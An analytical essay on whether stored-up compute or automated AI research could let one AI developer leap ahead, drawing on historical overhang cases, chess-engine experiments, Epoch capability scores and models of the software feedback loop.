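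The gain was also small relative to Anthropic's existing compute. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 added at most 24%, or less than two months of growth at 4x a year. Anthropic would have needed four such sites to double its compute. SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100e for its own AI developer after the deal, and has since agreed to rent more capacity to Google and the startup Reflection AI.

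### What a government could gather

A government could override contracts that a company has to respect. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what the United States could do if it pooled private AI compute and spent as large a share of its economy as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. At Apollo's peak that share was about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today.

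The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a training run by the end of 2027 is based on two calculations. In the first, spending $244 billion a year for three years on steadily improving chips would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The final estimate is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

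Electricity did not seem to be the limit. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts if they were all in one place, which is more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue.

Only about half of the two years comes from extra spending. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Understanding AI cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If that was also true at the end of 2025, a national project could have gathered at least 11 million running H100e, more than six times what OpenAI had. With these newer figures, pooling would bring progress forward by about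 16 months.

Private companies have already passed the level of spending in the scenario. The five large technology companies spent 2.3% of GDP on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, almost three times Apollo's peak share, although some of that money went abroad or to things other than AI. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute each year, it alone would have about 27 million H100e at the end of 2027. So a government that matched Apollo's peak share of GDP today would add much less to the existing trend than Berg and Ho expected in July 2025. It could still combine compute that is now spread across many projects into one.

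Even in this case, Berg and Ho assumed strong political support and plenty of money, and they left out the effect of so much buying on chip prices. They also point out that a government might start such a project during a conflict over Taiwan, when new chips would be hardest to get. Developers also normally run a series of smaller tests before a very large training run, which takes time no matter how many chips they have.

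### From overhang to shortage

Newman argues that AI has benefited from an overhang that is now running out. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Huge amounts of text were available for training, and most office work was already done on computers. He says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Much of what he calls an overhang was factory capacity rather than finished chips.

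He writes that demand is now rising faster than supply. One request to an AI agent can keep it working for hours, and software engineers often run many agents at once. Anthropic and other companies have tightened their usage limits. Rental prices for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, have started to rise sharply.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a large open model. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, which agents often need. Demand might be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so there may or may not have been a shortage at that point. The growth rates are more informative. Supply grows about 3.4x a year and demand perhaps 10x, so demand would triple relative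 to supply each year if both trends continued. Epoch AI stresses that the demand figures are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are.

Chips are scarce even though the leading developers use less than half of them, because most of the rest are busy and their users are willing to pay for them. The shortage doesn't change how much hardware a leader could redirect, but it makes doing so more expensive. This hurts a company that wants to buy chips quietly and gradually, since it has to outbid everyone else. It matters much less to a government that can requisition chips, or to Google, which can take them from its own cloud business if it accepts the lost revenue.

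### More capability from the same chips

The calculations so far hold software constant, but algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, is improving quickly. Newman writes in passing that the major American labs cut the cost of a given level of capability by 10x a year. Some of that fall must come from hardware, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If profit margins stayed the same, better software would account for the remaining factor of about 7.7.

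Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a much slower rate for training. They estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. Both rates can be right, because Newman's concerns the cost of using a model, which can fall quickly when a small new model matches a large old one. The training study also ends before most of the recent work on reasoning models.

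If OpenAI took every AI chip in the world, it would have about 8 times as much compute. Ordinary software progress would match that gain in two years at a rate of 2.8x a year, or in 11 months at 10x a year.

A large enough software gain could also recreate an overhang when every chip is in use. Suppose OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are all busy, and its researchers find a method that does the same work with a tenth of the compute. The existing work would then need only 174,000 H100e, freeing the other 1.57 million without OpenAI adding any chips. Its whole fleet could do work that previously required 17.4 million H100e, more than the world had running at the end of 2025.

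Gains of this size have so far arrived in many steps, and users have absorbed them along the way. Newman quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who points out that greater efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest models keep getting more expensive to use. An overhang would appear only if the improvement came faster than the company and its customers could find uses for it. A year's progress arriving in a week would be fast enough, though probably not if it were spread over the whole year.

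Running the same model more efficiently leaves less room for a sudden gain. In one technique, speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, and most large providers probably use it already. Epoch AI also estimated the theoretical output of a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 640,000 tokens per second, then lowered the estimate to 400,000 after comparing it with real tests. Perfect engineering would therefore add about 60% in that example. A tenfold gain would almost certainly need a different model that does the same work with far fewer operations.

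A developer can switch its chips to a new model that already exists as fast as engineers can install it. If the developer has instead discovered a better way to train models, it must first train a new one, and a large training run can take months.

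## Whether stored-up resources have caused sudden jumps before

If spare hardware tends to cause sudden jumps in AI, stored-up resources should have caused sudden jumps in other technologies too. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for such cases that found none.

The search used a narrow definition. A technology has to depend heavily on some input, as a fast car depends on its engine. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, has to stop its progress while the input keeps improving. When the obstacle is gone, the better input has to produce a burst of progress that returns the technology to its old trend. Some people expect this pattern in AI if a pause in development ends after several years of hardware growth.

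AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs from its own case studies and the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which show a technology's cost and production over time. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

### Fast cars, optical cables and warships

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the record in 1939, and drivers made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a larger study of technological trends, reports that the rate of progress rose from 1.8 miles per hour per year shortly before the first jet car to 164 after it.

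The burst lasted only two years and did not quite bring the record back to its prewar trend. It also happened in a field where few people spent much money. AI Impacts suggests that if land speed had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress would have been more gradual.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, showed no sign of an overhang. AI Impacts could not find good data on the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. But Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

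Optical cables fit the expected graph best. Their performance rose steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to trend. AI Impacts did not count them because the delay came from the technology itself. Engineers had to make three changes at once to move from the third generation to the fourth, while most other generations needed only one.

Leaving out optical cables makes sense for studying what happens after a ban, but less so for testing Bostrom's scenario, where hardware accumulates because researchers are still missing an idea. The cables are arguably a better comparison for that scenario than the jet cars. Even so, their catch-up was modest, since AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years of earlier progress.

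After the survey came out, a commenter proposed the United States Navy between the world wars as an exception. An arms treaty had limited battleship construction, while aircraft designers kept improving planes and engines. Once the war began, the navy expanded very quickly. Counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-size aircraft carrier, the commenter calculated that the navy grew from 7.3 carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945.

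The survey's author checked data on the total tonnage of many navies and found what looked like an overhang for the United States, and maybe Italy, but not for any other great power. A writer on naval history then convinced the author that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support ships and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of 10.

Better data might not settle the question, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country decides to spend on it. The United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without an earlier treaty. The better planes are more like an overhang, but counting carriers doesn't measure how much the planes added. The case is stronger evidence that a rich country can expand its forces quickly, since an eightfold increase over about four years means doubling about every 16 months.

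### Is AI different?

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so a better input wouldn't help them much after a pause. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

AI Impacts examined hundreds of graphs, but very few of them show an outside event stopping a technology's progress while its main input kept improving. The land speed record is one of the few, and it showed part of the expected effect. With so few tests, we can't tell from the survey how often an overhang would cause a jump when the conditions for one exist.

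AI Impacts partly answers the objection. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers didn't need their business. AI developers are major customers for GPUs and the only customers for TPUs, Google's AI chips. If they stopped buying, chips would probably improve more slowly. But this answer applies only to hardware that accumulates during a pause. If someone discovers a much better algorithm while developers are still buying chips, the chips to run it will already exist.

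### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts' larger study looked for sudden jumps from any cause, and measured each one by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose the record was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record was well outside any plausible continuation of it.

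The researchers examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused a jump of at least ten years. Only ten caused a jump that was both large and robust, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share should be lower among technologies in general. They also warn that the data probably contain many small errors.

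Some of the largest jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far without landing. When a modified bomber did so in 1919, the record suddenly reflected years of improvement in speed. AI Impacts calculates that the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. This resembles an overhang, although improvements in speed had accumulated rather than a stock of airplanes. Anyone who had followed the range of airplanes could also have predicted the jump.

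Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well the product did its job. The 16 trends in product features had 32 large jumps, while the 6 trends in product performance had none. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and it lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message, but it was so slow that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

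The researchers also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends that sharply changed pace, 14 had a jump at the same time as one of these changes. So the first large jump in a technology may be a sign of more fast progress to come.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. They were the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump of ten years, but for the contest the researchers had only two years of results from before the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Ten years is also a very high threshold for AI. A company that suddenly got three years ahead of its rivals would have an enormous lead, but the researchers would not have counted it as a jump.

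### Modern chess software on old computers

Researchers can measure an overhang fairly directly in chess, because old computers can run new programs. For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke played 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. Stockfish 8 is one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which examine huge numbers of possible moves. To slow Stockfish down, he limited how many positions it could examine in a game. He then estimated which year's computers could have examined that many in the normal time.

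In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke found that a later chess program, Stockfish 8, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. He estimated that the better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

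Hippke revised the result a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replacing general speed ratings for old processors with measurements of how fast Stockfish itself ran on them. By the new estimate, a home computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov in 1997 rather than 1994. PC programs of the time didn't reach his level until about 2006, so home computers were good enough roughly ten years before the software was. The dates are approximate, because Hippke's estimates of Stockfish's speed on older machines could be wrong by a factor of a few.

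The second experiment also shows how much extra computing power helps at different levels of play. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the available points.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain from the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,300 | 1903 | – |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 335 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 86 |
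| 136,500 | 2977 | 175 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 108 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 |

The gains are uneven but shrink a lot as programs get stronger. Doubling a chess program's computing power adds 335 points at the bottom of the range and only 14 at the top, where even 16 times as much computing power adds less than 100. A sudden supply of hardware would have made a weak program much stronger but barely improved a very strong one.

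These experiments show that hardware can be sufficient long before anyone writes the software to use it, but not that the software then arrives all at once. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. The largest jump that AI Impacts mentions in chess, in 2007, equalled a little over five years of progress. That jump may not be real, because Hippke thinks a jump at about this time, which he dates to 2008, is a quirk of the Swedish rating list that similar lists don't have.

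In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one, so efficiency doubled about every 19 months if progress was steady. Good home computers became about eight times faster over the same period. Hippke concluded that better software explained 50% to 70% of the improvement in chess programs and better hardware the rest, although he tested only very fast games.

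A home computer from 1997 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers at the time couldn't simply have written it. Hippke explains in a comment that Stockfish's developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, and a 1997 home computer would have been far too slow for that. Similarly, existing chips might be able to run a much better AI, but finding it could still take researchers years of experiments on many more chips.

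Chess may also overstate how useful old hardware would be for modern AI. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor. Some old machines can't run a large neural network. He still guessed that future algorithms would use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better, but one board game isn't much evidence for that.

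### Did language models jump or climb?

The growth of language models is a more direct test, because AI developers got a very large amount of new hardware in a few years. Second Thoughts gives a thousandfold increase since the start of 2022, which looks too high because the same article has capacity doubling every seven months. That rate would give an increase of less than 200-fold by the spring of 2026.

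The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives the following scores for some of the models that were the best when they came out.

| Model | Release | Score | Gain over the previous best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
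| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The clearest jump came in late 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Models without reasoning have improved by about 6 points a year, while Epoch AI puts the overall pace before April 2024 at about 8. At these rates, o1-mini was 7 to 11 months ahead of the old trend. If o1 belongs to the same jump, the two models put OpenAI 13 to 19 months ahead. That is a large gain for six months, but tiny compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' study. The scores are also uncertain, and at the low end of Epoch's range for o1-mini, its gain would be less than half as large.

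Progress then continued at about 14 points a year. The largest later gain over the previous best in the table was 3.2 points, by GPT-5.5 Pro, which was only about a month ahead of the new trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same combination of a one-time jump and faster growth in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

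Epoch AI's series of best models begins with GPT-4, so it leaves out the step up from GPT-3.5, which may have been an even larger jump. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113, 13 points below GPT-4. But other versions score up to 118, and Epoch AI advises caution with any estimates from before 2023. GPT-3.5 dates from about a year before GPT-4, so even a 13-point gain would be no faster than the pace since late 2024.

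More hardware did not directly raise scores. The best score hardly changed between March 2023 and February 2024, although Epoch AI's *Data Insights* mentions a surge in AI chip sales in 2023. Companies need time to install chips and train models on them, but the jump came only when developers found a new way to use their compute.

Reasoning models are therefore the best example of something like an overhang in AI so far. They use much more computation for each answer, and developers could run them on chips they already had. But developers also began to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. The changes came within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI can't tell how much each contributed to the jump.

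The index is a limited test of the overhang argument. It covers only models that companies have released, so a jump inside a company would show up late or not at all. Steadily rising scores could also hide a threshold like the one airplanes crossed in 1919. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026, but when Epoch tested them on real work, neither met the standard it expects of its employees. If future models improve steadily and pass that standard on many tasks at about the same time, their usefulness could jump even though their scores don't.

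## Whether more compute would produce a jump

A developer that suddenly gets more chips can train a larger model, or it can run more AI researchers and experiments to look for better methods. Past models give a fairly good idea of how much a larger training run would help. Using the chips for research could help far more, because better methods also make better AI researchers, but estimates of how much more vary enormously.

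### A larger training run

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with training compute:

points gained = 6.5 × ln(increase in compute)

Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. The returns diminish, because each further 4.5 points costs twice as much compute as the last.

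If OpenAI had taken over all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 and made its training runs eight times larger, its score would have risen by 13.5 points, according to the formula. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so this would be almost a year of progress. It is slightly more than the 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the clearest jump in the index so far. A developer that doubled its compute would gain about four months of progress. An eightfold increase equals 18 months of growth in compute, but it gives only about a year of progress because better software also raises scores every year.

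*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, counting better algorithms as extra chips. A developer would have to multiply its compute by eight about six times in a row to match that increase.

The gain would also take months to arrive. Large training runs can last three months or more, and eight times as many chips can't finish one in an eighth of the time, because many of the calculations have to wait for earlier ones. The developer also needs experiments to find a design that works at the new size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. In principle, OpenAI could have made its final runs up to ten times larger without buying more chips, but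 it evidently thought the experiments were more useful.

The formula may understate what a sudden supply of chips would do. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. As long as compute is the smaller of the two, eight times the compute gives 64 times the capability, because the new chips also let the developer use algorithms it already had but couldn't use before. But in that case, better algorithms alone would soon stop helping. So the same evidence suggests that a hardware overhang is more dangerous and that rapid progress without new hardware is less likely.

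### Millions of AI researchers

The research route needs AI that can do the work of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of these automated researchers one company could run. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Using the same method as Epoch AI's count of digital workers, they estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers.

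This assumes that an AI with expert ability takes no more compute to run than today's models, and it uses all of OpenAI's inference compute. Even so, research would not necessarily go thousands of times faster. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the last tenth, research would go ten times faster, and adding another million AIs would not speed it up further.

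A tenfold speed-up would still be a very large change. Progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. What happens afterwards depends on whether the AIs' own discoveries keep increasing the pace.

### The software feedback loop

Here, "software level" means the amount of AI research that a fixed set of chips can do. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. Let r be the number of times the software level doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AIs do all the research, the time each software doubling takes can be derived in four steps.

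1. To double the software level, the AIs have to multiply the total amount of research by 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
3. After each doubling, the AIs do research twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

At r = 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the software level doubles at a constant rate. If r is higher, each doubling is faster than the last, and if it is lower, each is slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is Forethought's rough estimate for current progress in language model efficiency.

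| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

A doubling takes six months with mostly human researchers. If automation first made research ten times faster, the times in the last column would all be one-tenth as long. Even at r = 0.7, the first five doublings would then take only six months, after which the same chips could do 32 times as much work. Progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1, but even a slowing feedback loop could produce a jump that gives its owner a large lead.

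Much of the disagreement about "recursive self-improvement" comes from mixing up questions like these. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself without people.

#### What is r?

The best available estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. Two of the three include values below 1, with one extending down to 0.38.

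Chan and colleagues use these estimates in a slightly more general model:

rate of software progress = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the software level and E is the research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. In this model r equals λ ÷ β. The averages over the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

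The value of λ looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the standard model, in which λ can't exceed 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress no longer accelerates. If r stays at 1.39 instead, progress still accelerates, but takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. We probably can't determine from the data which of these is right.

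The estimates may also be too high or too low for other reasons. Researchers made the past discoveries while their compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to their ideas may be due to the additional chips. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may be able to do things that no number of mediocre ones could.

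### Why the acceleration has to stop

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. Nobody expects this to happen. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues accept this, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before r falls that far.

Ord adds that the time needed to design a new system, train it and put it to work could limit progress even if ideas never ran out. The usual equations leave out this delay, which Ord calls the generation time, and treat each improvement as if it helped with the next one immediately. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds of improvement can happen before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount.

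Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but it is a much weaker reason to expect gradual growth, because a finite jump could still be enormous. If each round took three months and squared the level of capability, a system at level 10 would reach 100, then 10,000, then 100 million within nine months. The example is purely mathematical, and nothing suggests that AI could improve at that rate.

### What extra chips add to the loop

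In the simplest version of the model, a company with eight times as many chips runs eight times as many AI researchers, and every doubling takes an eighth of the time. At r = 1.2, ten doublings would take less than five months instead of more than three years. This is the strongest connection between hardware overhangs and a sudden lead, because a leader that took its chips from elsewhere could run the same loop much faster than a rival with equally good software.

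But the extra chips don't change r. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) makes this point with a number that compares how strongly an improvement speeds up later research with how quickly research is getting harder. As with the reproduction number of an infection, the threshold is 1. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effect dies away. In his basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing this number.

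Burtsev also shows that compute can't speed up the amplification indefinitely. If the number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, however many chips the company has. To go faster, it has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

Improvements also spread between companies. In Burtsev's model, the AI industry can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does. Progress would then accelerate for everyone who shares in the improvements, and a company that cut itself off might lose the acceleration.

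### The dispute over bottlenecks

Forethought argues that a software loop could run on fixed hardware, though it expects two main obstacles. The chips limit how many experiments the AIs can run, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought thinks better algorithms can ease both problems, because algorithmic progress has historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. AIs could also improve an existing model with better tools or extra training instead of training a new one from scratch.

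Critics doubt that reducing the compute each experiment needs would solve the first problem. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth of the compute of a full training run. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but developers also use them to train a more capable model on the same chips. An informative experiment still has to use a hundredth of the compute of that training run, so the company can't run any more experiments than before. Under this assumption, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible.

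Researchers may not need such large tests. They can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do. If they must, compute becomes more valuable to a leader, because new chips would remove the bottleneck that holds up its researchers.

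#### Can millions of AIs work on one problem?

Even with unlimited experiments, a company might not be able to make use of all its AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles all the inputs can double the output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first.

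Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, try them, and use the results to choose what to try next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more engineers work at once. He calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that standard growth models leave it out. In his model, useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work, whichever is scarcer.

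What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculation holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

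Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AIs take over from human researchers, because AIs should be easier to coordinate. That gain might matter more to a leader than the long-run growth rate. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, to see at what group size adding more agents stops helping.

Other tasks may be hard to automate at all. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose half the cost of running a model comes from a part that AIs are good at improving and half from a part they can't improve. If the AIs eliminate the first cost, the company can run twice as many copies, but then progress stops until someone improves the other part. AIs could also get much better at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at work where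 feedback is slow. A company might then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in fields such as biology or military planning.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model forecasts the combined effect of larger training runs and automated research. It assumes that the algorithms of the time could automate all cognitive work if developers used enough compute. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10³⁶ FLOP of training, and that automating 20% of the work would take a ten-thousandth as much. In the model, AIs take over more tasks as training runs grow and algorithms improve. Davidson assumes that once AIs can do about 6% of cognitive work, investors notice and spending rises. The AIs also speed up research on software and hardware.

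With these assumptions, AIs automate 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between these two points, which is about three and a half years. This definition is narrower than the usual one, in which takeoff continues until AI is far more capable than people.

In the model, a jump depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation, which nobody has measured. If it needs 10,000 times as much, an eightfold increase covers less than a quarter of the distance on a logarithmic scale. If it needs only ten times as much, the same increase covers almost all of it, and a leader could go from having a useful assistant to having a complete replacement for human researchers in one training run.

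A critic who went through the code also found that, in the model, making the hardest tasks harder to automate makes the easiest ones easier, which doesn't make much sense. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, 5% automation becomes about twelve times easier, and investors notice AI's potential two and a half years earlier. This happens because a formula spaces all the levels of automation according to the distance between 20% and 100%.

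The critic also had a more general objection. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means AI reaches full automation earlier. This is true in the model if a user changes only the distance between the two levels. In reality, whatever slows the takeoff might also delay full automation. A shortage of good training data, for example, could hold up automation of the last tasks and discourage investors. The model is useful for working out what assumptions imply, but agreement between many runs is not evidence that the assumptions are right.

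### How far AI has automated AI research

By 2026, researchers had data on the automation of AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In its R&D Automation Index, the share of research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The companies measured these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for its index.

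These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Companies may also be writing more code because it now takes less effort. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they estimated that AI made them only about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both estimates are people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

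The overall pace of progress has changed less. Anthropic said in a system card, the safety report published with a new model, that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace. This is also the company's own assessment, but it fits the steady rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024. Engineers can become much more productive without doubling the pace if they have to wait for experiments or decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it won't inevitably become able to.

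AI systems also fail at some of the work. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But they expect much more automation within a few years, and say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

#### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

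Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per point × points from better algorithms

They set the return to research, which plays the same role as r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. Better algorithms should raise a model's score as much as extra compute does, which gives 6.5 for the last quantity. One more point on the Epoch index would then have to increase research effort by about 15%.

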